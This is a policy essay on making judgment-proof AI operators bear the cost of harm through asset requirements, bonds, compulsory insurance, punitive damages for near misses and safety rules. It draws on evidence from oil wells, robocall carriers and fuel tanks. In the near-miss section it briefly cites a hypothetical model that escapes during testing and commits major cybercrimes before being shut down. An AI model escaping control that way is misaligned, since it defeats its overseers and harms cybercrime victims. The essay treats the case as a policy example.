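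For the automated legal service in the earlier example, the expected harm from a careless service, p(0)h, is 10% of 1,000, or 100 (in thousands of pounds). If the service is worth 30 to its average owner, the state should exclude the poorest owners. If it is worth 150, the state should exclude nobody, because even a careless service does more good than harm.

The best requirement is always lower than the full harm. If the full harm is 1,000, an owner with 990 to lose is almost as careful as one with 1,000. Excluding the owner with 990 would prevent hardly any harm and might deprive society of a useful service.

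In one of Shavell's examples, the best asset requirement is only half the harm. An activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and should stay out, while the rest would gain 15 and should take part. Someone with assets of 50 expects to pay 5, just enough to cancel a gain of 5, so a requirement of 50 keeps out everyone who should stay out. But it also keeps out people who would gain 15 and own less than 50.

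Shavell thought financial requirements tend to do harm when a firm's victims are customers who can judge its risks, but few victims of careless legal services or nudification tools are such customers.

### How a bond changes care

In Shavell's main model, people can't add to their assets, so an asset requirement excludes those with too little and doesn't change how careful everyone else is. If an operator's owner has money elsewhere, a bond can also increase what the operator has at stake, which is why Pitchford suggested requiring owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money in their firms.

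Suppose the owner of the legal service has 40 within the court's reach and posts another 210 from savings abroad. The owner now has 250 to lose and raises care from 1 to 4. The risk of an error falls from 5% to 2%, and the cost to society falls from 51 to 24.

Those figures leave out the cost of tying up the money. If the 210 could earn 5 percentage points more in the business than on deposit, the bond costs 10.5 a year. The table shows how this affects the best bond size.

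| Bond | Total at stake | Care | Risk | Cost to society before capital | Cost of capital | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 5% | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| 150 | 190 | 3.4 | 2.3% | 26.3 | 7.5 | 33.8 |
| 210 | 250 | 4 | 2% | 24 | 10.5 | 34.5 |
| 960 | 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 | 48 | 67 |

On these assumptions, a bond of about 150 is best. A bond large enough to cover the whole harm would be worse than no bond, because it would reduce the combined cost of accidents and care by 32 but add 48 in capital costs.

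The bond of 210 also discourages some owners from opening. It raises the owner's cost from 3 to 19.5, so a service worth 10 stays closed. A service worth 30 still opens, although it costs society 34.5. Society's net loss from it is 4.5, compared with 21 without the bond.

All of this assumes the owner would personally lose the 210. If the company borrows the money and goes bankrupt after an error, the lender loses the 210 and the owner still loses only 40, so the owner has no reason to take more care.

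A surety bond has the same weakness. Suppose a surety guarantees 250 for the operator with 40. After an error it would pay 250 and recover 40, a loss of 210, so at a 5% risk it expects to lose 10.5 a year and must charge at least that. The victims get more money, and the operator thinks harder about whether to open. But the operator's care stays at 1 unless the surety charges careful operators less or requires the owner to put up a house as security. Sureties often set terms like these, which is the main reason to expect surety bonds to make operators more careful.

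Bonds suit a wealthy company that keeps most of its assets beyond the reach of UK courts. A firm with £50 million abroad and £10,000 in the UK can easily post a £210,000 bond, and it can't then move that money out of the court's reach. A minimum-asset rule would be less useful against such a firm, unless the rule counted only assets in the UK and required the firm to keep them there.

For deliberate harm, the bond has to be large compared with the gain. In the earlier example, the operator of the nudification site would close it only if more than 300 were at stake. The state could already collect 100, so the bond would have to exceed 200 and the fine 300. No government would license a nudification site in return for a bond. But if every image-editing app had to post one, an operator who disguised a nudification tool as an ordinary editor would lose the bond each time someone discovered the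 disguise.

### Oil wells in Texas

The best evidence on posted money comes from oil and gas. A driller is supposed to plug its wells when they stop producing, but a small company can avoid the cost by going bankrupt first. In 2001, Texas passed a law that required drillers to buy coverage for environmental damage exceeding their assets, usually through a surety bond or letter of credit. The premiums depended on each driller's finances and safety record, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

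*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) estimated the new rule's effects by using the different times at which companies came under it, as their licences came up for renewal. It found that small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Larger firms with better records took over most of that production. Some high-cost drilling, which may have been costing society more than it was worth, stopped altogether. An earlier version of the study estimated that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately. Most were small, and they were more likely than other firms to have poor environmental records.

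These results fit Shavell's prediction that a requirement screens out careless firms with few assets. Some of the improvement may also have come from the remaining small firms taking more care.

The Texas bonds were much too small to pay for plugging the wells, though. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* explains that a company's bond depends on how many wells it has. The most a company had to post was $250,000, for 100 wells or more, so a company with 1,000 wells posted $250 for each. Plugging a well usually costs tens of thousands of dollars, and taxpayers may have to pay the difference.

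The shortfall extends beyond Texas. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined the largest American oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The companies had bought $281 million in bonds, less than 20% of their own $1.6 billion estimate of their environmental liabilities. Under a high-end projection, cleaning up their 57,000 wells could cost $10.3 billion, or about $180,000 a well, compared with about $4,900 a well in bonds.

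These small bonds improved behaviour in Texas, probably because a driller with a bad record had trouble finding a surety it could afford. If so, the vetting mattered more than the size of the bond, and even an undersized bond can keep out some bad operators. But an undersized bond leaves victims or taxpayers with most of the bill when a bonded company fails.

Companies can also get round a bond by selling the liability. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. If an AI company's bond depended on the company's size, it could move its riskiest service into a tiny new company and post almost nothing. Basing the bond on the service's risk would avoid this.

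### Bonds for telephone carriers

American regulators are considering bonds for telephone carriers, including those that carry calls with AI-generated voices. The FCC keeps a register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, which has over 11,000 entries. American carriers may accept calls directly from another provider only if that provider is listed in it.

Getting onto the register is cheap. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, found a business that offered to set up a Wyoming company and complete a list of telecoms registrations for $2,000, payable in cryptocurrency. A search of the database for one Wyoming street returned over fifty entries. Some scammers set up "imposter" carriers to put their own calls onto the network, though an address like that doesn't prove fraud.

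The National Consumer Law Center wants every provider on the register to post at least $250,000, and perhaps $1 million if it has a bad record. Premiums for existing telemarketing bonds are usually 1% to 10% of the bond's value, so a $250,000 surety bond would cost $2,500 to $25,000 a year. A surety checks its customers' identity and credit so that it knows whom to pursue if it has to pay. The FCC would get that vetting at almost no cost to itself.

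More than twenty states already require some form of telemarketing bond, including $10,000 in Texas, $50,000 in Florida and $100,000 in California. In one Florida case, the FTC and the state returned more than $557,000 to victims of a credit-card scam. The individuals behind the scam had agreed to pay $425,000, and most of the other $132,000 came from bonds posted by the companies involved. The bonds supplied less than a quarter of the money, but the companies had not defended the case, and the authorities might never have collected that share without the bonds.

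The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) asked in March whether carriers that bring foreign calls into the country should post bonds. In July, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) asked whether providers in the database should obtain a letter of credit. The FCC expected this to screen out bad providers, discourage others from applying and make fines easier to collect. It also expected that removed providers would find it harder to return under new names, since each new entry would need a new letter of credit.

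The Senate passed a similar measure, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, by unanimous consent, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Senate Passes Markey Amendments to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls* (2026). It provides for a bond of up to $100,000 for certain providers, and MS Law Group's *Proposed Robocall Legislation Signals Tougher Enforcement Ahead* says that established, compliant providers would be exempt. A House subcommittee sent its own version to the full committee on 1 September, the latest step listed in FastDemocracy's *Foreign Robocall Elimination Act* (2025).

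In November, the FCC was still receiving comments on its July proposals. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports that 49 attorneys general want providers to show evidence of solvency before joining the register.

Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million over the fake Biden calls without having posted a bond, so requiring one would have made little difference. Bonds are more useful against the imposter carriers, which can abandon a $2,000 company and start another.

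### How much, and who decides

The National Consumer Law Center defends its $250,000 figure by noting that the median loss to a scam call is $1,500, so 167 victims would lose about that much. The Senate's $100,000 limit would cover about 67 losses of that size. An imposter carrier can place millions of calls a day, so either sum could run out quickly.

Deterrence depends on the carrier's profit, which is harder to find out. If a carrier has a 20% chance of losing a $100,000 bond and has no other reachable assets, the bond deters it only if it expects to make less than $20,000. The FCC asked whether the bond amount should vary with a provider's size, traffic or revenue. Traffic seems the best of these measures for catching imposters, because a new shell company has no revenue history but can't do much harm without making many calls.

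The authority also needs a rule for when the operator loses the money. The National Consumer Law Center would require an FCC fine or a court judgment before the money is forfeited, including a judgment against a company that never appeared in court. This protects honest carriers from losing money on an accusation alone, but the authority still has to win its case before it can take the money. The FCC has asked whether taking a bond would legally count as a fine. If it does, the Justice Department might have to sue before the FCC could collect the money, as it must for an unpaid fine.

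At the other extreme, the FCC asked whether it could take part of the bond each time someone reports an illegal call. It recognised that angry customers might file false reports to hurt their phone company. A better compromise might be to suspend the operator quickly when the evidence is strong, and take the money only after a hearing. A suspended operator has a reason to want a quick hearing because it can't trade, whereas one that owes a fine usually benefits from delay.

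Victims and the state may compete for the same bond. The FCC's $6 million fine over the Biden calls would have used up a $100,000 bond and left nothing for the voters. California avoids this problem by reserving its telemarketing bond for people who have lost money.

The money also has to stay in place after the operator closes. A client of an AI legal service might not discover a missed deadline for a year, by which time the owner could have shut the company and withdrawn the deposit. Bankruptcy could also put the money out of reach. In 2015 the FCC required a $500,000 bond from some satellite companies and refused letters of credit, because a bankruptcy might have stopped it from drawing on them. Its July proposal would require a lawyer's opinion on bankruptcy with each letter of credit.

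### The burden on small companies

A two-person legal start-up with £40,000 can't post another £210,000 in cash. A surety bond for that amount would cost it between £2,100 and £21,000 a year at the usual rates. New companies with no financial record tend to pay the higher rates or have to provide security, so an honest start-up may pay more than an older company that takes less care.

Exemptions reduce the burden, but dishonest operators can pretend to qualify for them. The FCC suggested waiving the letter of credit for providers that have operated for three years. It is also looking into whether some people keep dummy entries on the register to use when the FCC removes a bad provider. If so, a dummy entry would become more valuable after three years, unless the FCC required proof that the provider had been carrying calls.

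Requiring a bond from a whole industry can be an expensive way to stop a few offenders. Suppose that 1,000 image-editing companies each had to post £200,000, at a capital cost of 5% a year, or £10 million a year in total. If the bonds stopped ten disguised nudification tools, the cost would be £1 million a year per tool. Stopping a tool with thousands of victims might be worth that much, but the lawful companies would bear nearly all of the cost.

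An authority could ask for bonds only from companies that have already caused trouble. The FCC raised this option for carriers to which investigators have traced illegal calls, or which it has removed from the register. Most honest companies would then pay nothing, but an operator could avoid the bond by starting again under a new name, as many already do to escape fines.

### Operators whom nobody can shut out

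An operator will post a bond only if it can't do business without one. State telemarketing bonds haven't ended illegal calls, presumably because people willing to break telemarketing laws will break the bond law too. A bond for carriers has a better chance of working because the FCC can cut off carriers that don't post one. In November 2026 it gave American carriers two days to stop accepting traffic from eight providers that had ignored requests to trace calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

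Websites don't have to join a register like that. A company in Belize can open a nudification site to British visitors without asking anyone's permission, and it would probably ignore a demand for a bond just as it ignores a fine. Ofcom would first need a quick way to block sites that hadn't posted a bond.

Companies that control something the operator needs could ask for the money themselves. A seller of model access could take a deposit from new customers, and an app store could take one from developers of image tools. If the developer of the 19 disguised apps that Apple removed had posted $10,000 for each, the removals would have cost it $190,000. But $10,000 is more than most hobbyists could afford, and an app store that lost many developers would have little reason to keep requiring deposits.

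Governments have more leverage when their own agencies are the customers. A country could forbid its police to use any facial-recognition company, including Clearview AI, that had not posted a bond there. Clearview would then have a reason to post one if it wanted the business, but not if it was content to sell elsewhere while keeping Europeans' faces in its database.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home doesn't need a carrier, an app store or a government contract, so nobody can require them to post a bond.

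## Would compulsory insurance work, and what of harms too large to insure?

A small company that can't spare £210,000 for a bond may still be able to pay a yearly insurance premium. Unlike a surety, an insurer that pays the victims doesn't then try to recover the money from the company.

People once thought liability insurance immoral. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, recounts that it met serious objections in several European countries and that the Soviet Union banned it. Today insurers make more than 90% of liability payments for accidents in the United States.

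Companies with few assets still have little reason to buy insurance. The operator of the automated legal service with £40,000 in reachable assets bears a cost of £3,000 a year uninsured and £19,000 with full cover. Some thinly funded AI companies buy insurance anyway because their customers require it. According to Trout, general liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of selling to large businesses. But the clients of an AI legal service are unlikely to ask for proof of insurance, so the government would have to require it, as it does for drivers.

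### What the insurer can see

Suppose the law requires the legal service to carry full cover of 1,000. If the insurer can see how much checking the owner does, it charges a fair premium of 100/(1 + x), where x is the level of care. More checking cuts the premium, so the owner chooses care of 9 and pays a premium of 10. The owner's total cost of 19 equals the cost to society. An owner with 40 to lose therefore takes as much care as one with 1,000, and a service worth only 10 a year stays closed, as it should, because running it would cost society 19.

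If the insurer can't see whether the owner does any checking, the premium is the same either way and the owner loses nothing when an error happens, so the owner does none. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that a party has less reason to take care when someone else bears the loss. Without checking, the risk is 10%, so the insurer has to charge 100 to break even, and an owner with 40 can't pay. The service closes even if it is worth 150 a year, unless the owner can borrow against its future income.

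The same mandate can make matters worse when the operator is richer. An operator with assets of 250 spends 4 on checking when uninsured. It can afford the premium of 100, but with full cover it stops checking, and the cost to society rises from 24 to 100.

The law can avoid most of this damage by requiring only that a company's assets and insurance together reach a set sum. Shavell found that most of the statutes he examined do this. If the sum is 1,000, the operator with 250 buys insurance for the rest and still loses everything it owns if there is an error. The premium of about 16 leaves it with slightly less to lose, so its care falls from 4 to 3.8.

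| Operator's assets | Insurance | Care | Risk | Operator's own cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 1 | 5% | 3 | 51 |
| 40 | Full cover, care visible | 9 | 1% | 19 | 19 |
| 40 | Full cover, care hidden | Can't afford the premium | – | – | – |
| 250 | None | 4 | 2% | 9 | 24 |
| 250 | Full cover, care hidden | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 250 | Cover for the gap only, care hidden | 3.8 | 2.1% | 24.5 | 24.5 |

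Shavell proved a general version of this in 2005. When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does more good than the best asset requirement, because it makes people more careful as well as keeping some of them out of the activity. When insurers can't observe care, either requirement can be better. The right amount of compulsory cover may be less than the full harm, since some people whose activity is worth having can't afford the premium for more. But partial cover leaves part of the original problem, because, as Logue (1994) points out in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, a company can be insured and still be judgment-proof for any loss above the policy's limit.

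An insurer that can't watch its customers can still raise their premiums after a claim. That gives an established law firm a reason to be careful, but it means less to a start-up that may not exist next year.

### Petrol stations and drivers

The best evidence that insurers can make small firms more careful comes from underground fuel tanks in America, most of them at petrol stations. From 1988, federal rules required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it, typically for a flat fee of about $100 a tank each year, so the owner of a rusting steel tank paid the same as the owner of a new fibreglass one. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own to new claims and made owners buy private insurance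 from July 1995.

Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004, one insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change. Yearly leaks per 100 sites fell from 6.51 in 1990–94 to 2.56 in 1996–2003 in Michigan, and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois. The difference amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

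That estimate assumes that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. But Michigan started with more leaks, so its rate had further to fall. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a lot. Yin and colleagues also checked whether Michigan had fewer leaks because more of its petrol stations had closed, and found that sites had closed at almost the same rate in both states. Private insurance seems to have led owners to replace or close their worst tanks sooner.

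The study compares two kinds of compulsory insurance, because every owner in it had to have cover. It shows that pricing by risk matters a great deal, but it can't show what would have happened if owners had been allowed to go uninsured.

Car insurance provides that comparison, but the result is less encouraging. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all 50 American states and Washington, DC, from 1970 to 1998, when many states were making insurance compulsory. The mandates cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Using only the changes in insurance that the mandates caused, Cohen and Dehejia found that each percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more road deaths, apparently because newly insured people drove less carefully.

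Multiplying the two results suggests that a mandate raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the mandates' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear change, possibly because people who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and drove more carefully to avoid attention. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, also found that deaths tended to be higher where states had raised the minimum amount of cover.

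Shavell's theory would predict this contrast, because an insurer can check whether a tank has double walls but, in the period these studies cover, could not observe how someone drove.

An AI service has something in common with both. It can change overnight when its owner switches to a new model, whereas a tank changes little for decades. But an insurer can test the service at any time with thousands of sample questions, and if it can measure the errors, it doesn't need to see the owner's effort. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* proposes that insurers monitor AI legal services continuously and tie premiums to their performance, with deductibles (the part of each loss that the company pays itself). Such tests should be good at catching frequent mistakes but are less likely to reveal a rare systematic error that affects thousands of clients at once.

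### Why scammers can't be insured

Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose. Shavell explains this on economic rather than moral grounds. The policyholder can avoid the loss by not committing the act, so the exclusion exposes it to no risk, and covering the act would raise the premium by more than avoiding it would cost. American law also restricts cover for crimes and for punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment.

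If a nudification site earns 60 a year and does 1,000 of harm, no market could exist for its insurance, because an insurer that had to compensate the victims would charge at least 1,000. Compulsory insurance would therefore amount to a ban on the site, and someone would still have to enforce it. A site run from Belize could avoid insurance more easily than a driver can. Even though cars carry number plates and the police can stop them, about one in ten American drivers remained uninsured under the mandates that Cohen and Dehejia studied.

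Trout accepts this limit, writing that "Insurers will never replace the police." A mandate is suited to careless companies, including providers that never meant their tools to produce fake nudes but left out safeguards.

Compulsory insurance would also do little to help Ofcom collect its fines. Insurers often can't cover fines, so an insured start-up would still have to pay them from its own assets. This restriction makes sense because if insurance paid the fine, the cost would fall on the insurer and its other customers, and the offender would feel it only through a higher premium. Shavell adds that banning insurance can make people more careful when they dislike risk and insurers can't monitor them. So the law can reasonably require a company to insure against its victims' claims but forbid it to insure against its fines.

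### The market for AI insurance

Most insurance for AI risk is in policies that don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent coverage and warns that insurers are carrying a risk they have neither measured nor charged for. It cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. Several of Trout's co-authors work in insurance, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market.

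Which policy pays depends on the harm. A general liability policy may pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injures someone. A few cyber policies may pay if a carelessly built agent makes a data breach worse. According to Trout, insurance brokers in 2025 generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen by then, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Courts also tend to interpret ambiguous policy wording in the customer's favour.

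Insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In November 2025 the trade press reported that Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion protects the insurer from a risk it never priced, but the victims of a start-up with few assets may then get no compensation.

Some insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, though Trout and colleagues describe this cover as early and inconsistent. They believe a single business could buy billions of dollars of it by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents and agreed on standards. Past claims are a poor guide to prices because the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices on test results instead.

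A harder problem is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Insurers use all their customers' premiums to pay for the accidents of a few, which relies on losses being mostly unrelated. A fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. An AI legal service that rents its model could have its own policy and still not be covered for its most serious kind of error.

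The largest developers appear to hold little insurance for their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thought commercial insurers could cover. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

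Proposals to make AI insurance compulsory have made little progress. The European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems in 2020. The European Commission left it out of the AI liability directive it proposed in 2022, and abandoned the directive in 2025.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Insurance scholars disagree about whether insurers make industries safer. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. In other industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability. In a December 2025 paper, Trout tries to work out when insurers will make an industry safer.

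Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only under two conditions. Companies must be taking too little care for a reason that an insurer can correct, and the insurer's work to prevent losses must outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. A shortage of assets is one reason for carelessness, and he finds others among the leading AI developers. They are racing for customers, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each would share the benefits of its safety research with rivals who paid nothing for it. A disaster at one company would also damage the others' reputations.

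The case for insurance is weakest where the victims are customers and strongest for rare disasters that hurt outsiders. But ordinary policies are least useful for those disasters, because they nearly always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for any one error.

Trout therefore wants a law that makes a few leading developers insure against catastrophes, without requiring cover for routine harms. His ideal insurer would be a single specialised mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, and so have a reason to ask how they test their models. He would forbid pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself. A captive pays claims with its owner's money, so no outsider has a stake in checking the owner's work.

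He does not expect this to solve judgment-proofness at the largest companies. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, the fair premium is $20 million, which is tiny for a company with revenue in the hundreds of billions. Any improvement would have to come from the insurer's inspections and its conditions for cover. For smaller developers, he thinks insurance would reliably make up for the missing assets.

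The plan depends on the mutual being strict with its owners. A single insurer has no competitors, so it doesn't need to lower its standards to win customers. But if it is lax, there is no other insurer to compare it with, and the few companies that own it would all save money in the short run by enforcing weak standards on one another.

### Damages for near misses

Losses from the worst disasters would exceed both the insurance and the assets of the largest developers. Suppose that a developer owns $200 billion and its models could cause a $2 trillion catastrophe. Suppose also that a precaution costing $1 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution is worth $2 billion a year to society but only $200 million to the developer, which can lose no more than it owns. The developer skips it for the same reason that the operator with 40 skips most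 of its checking.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because courts can't collect $2 trillion after a catastrophe, he would have them award punitive damages after near misses, when the sums are small enough to collect. A near miss is an incident that does limited harm but could easily have been far worse, such as Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The punitive damages would be added to compensation and reflect the disaster that might have happened.

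Suppose there are 50 near misses for every catastrophe, each doing $10 million of harm. Dividing $2 trillion by 50 gives punitive damages of $40 billion for each near miss, which the developer can pay. The developer expects a near miss about once in ten years. If the precaution halves the chance of near misses as well as catastrophes, it saves the developer $2 billion a year in expected damages, so it makes sense to spend $1 billion on the precaution.

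Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so a court's ratio of 50 would be a guess about how close a particular incident came to one. If the true ratio were 500, the right award would be $4 billion, and the court would have awarded ten times too much. Some disasters may also arrive without any near misses, and developers would have a strong reason to hide the near misses that do occur.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a condition Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is 4,000 times the compensation.

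### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors if they might owe far more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool. As of 2024, the operator of a large plant had to buy $500 million of cover from a group of insurers. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would have to contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor. Together, the two layers provided a little over $16 billion. The industry is not liable for damage above that sum, and Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims.

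The pool gives each operator a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects plants and compares them with one another. Fear of losing public support and of stricter regulation probably mattered at least as much as the possible bills.

Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI, with a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond earn interest, and lose their money if the disaster happens. One argument for setting this up early is that insurers may withdraw after a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars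 in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way.

The main objection to the nuclear model is the limit on liability. If AI developers had to pay a combined $200 billion towards a $2 trillion loss and the state covered the rest without charging them for it, they would bear a tenth of the harm. The subsidy would be largest for the companies with the most dangerous models. Removing the limit wouldn't help by itself, because a bankrupt company couldn't pay the rest.

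Trout proposes that the government charge for its promise. In this example, the fair price for covering $1.8 trillion at a 0.2% risk is $3.6 billion a year. A developer that took the $1 billion precaution would halve the risk and therefore the fee, saving $1.8 billion a year, so the precaution would again be worth taking. This avoids waiting for a near miss. But the government still has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and developers would lobby for a low estimate.

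### Safety rules

A regulator can also fine a company for skipping a precaution before anyone is hurt. The fine has to outweigh what the company saved, which may be far less than the harm it risked. If the precaution costs $1 billion and the regulator catches half the companies that skip it, any fine above $2 billion is enough. A company with $200 billion can pay that, even though it could not pay for the catastrophe the precaution is meant to prevent. For very large harms, this makes safety rules more promising than damages, provided the company has assets the regulator can reach.

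In his 1984 paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell argued that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might do or would probably escape being sued, and that liability works better when companies know more than the regulator about their risks and how to reduce them.

AI developers usually know more than regulators, which is the strongest objection to safety rules. A regulator that orders the wrong test wastes money and may give everyone false confidence. A rule can also go out of date within months and may take years to change. The regulator needs to know which precautions work, though it doesn't need to know the exact chance of a catastrophe, as it would to set a premium.

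Rules are also easier to enforce against a few large developers than against thousands of small firms. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) studied fuel tanks and found that firms may ignore orders to manage their risks, and that small firms escape fines for leaks through bankruptcy. They concluded that insurance can work where both orders and fines fail. An insurer that has to pay for leaks has its own reason to inspect petrol stations, and may do so more often than the state.

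California tried to work around the regulator's lack of knowledge in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The act requires large developers to publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, and penalises them for not following those plans. A developer can update its plan as the technology changes, but it can also write a weak one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a company that saved $1 billion on testing by breaking its plan would still be well ahead after paying hundreds of fines.
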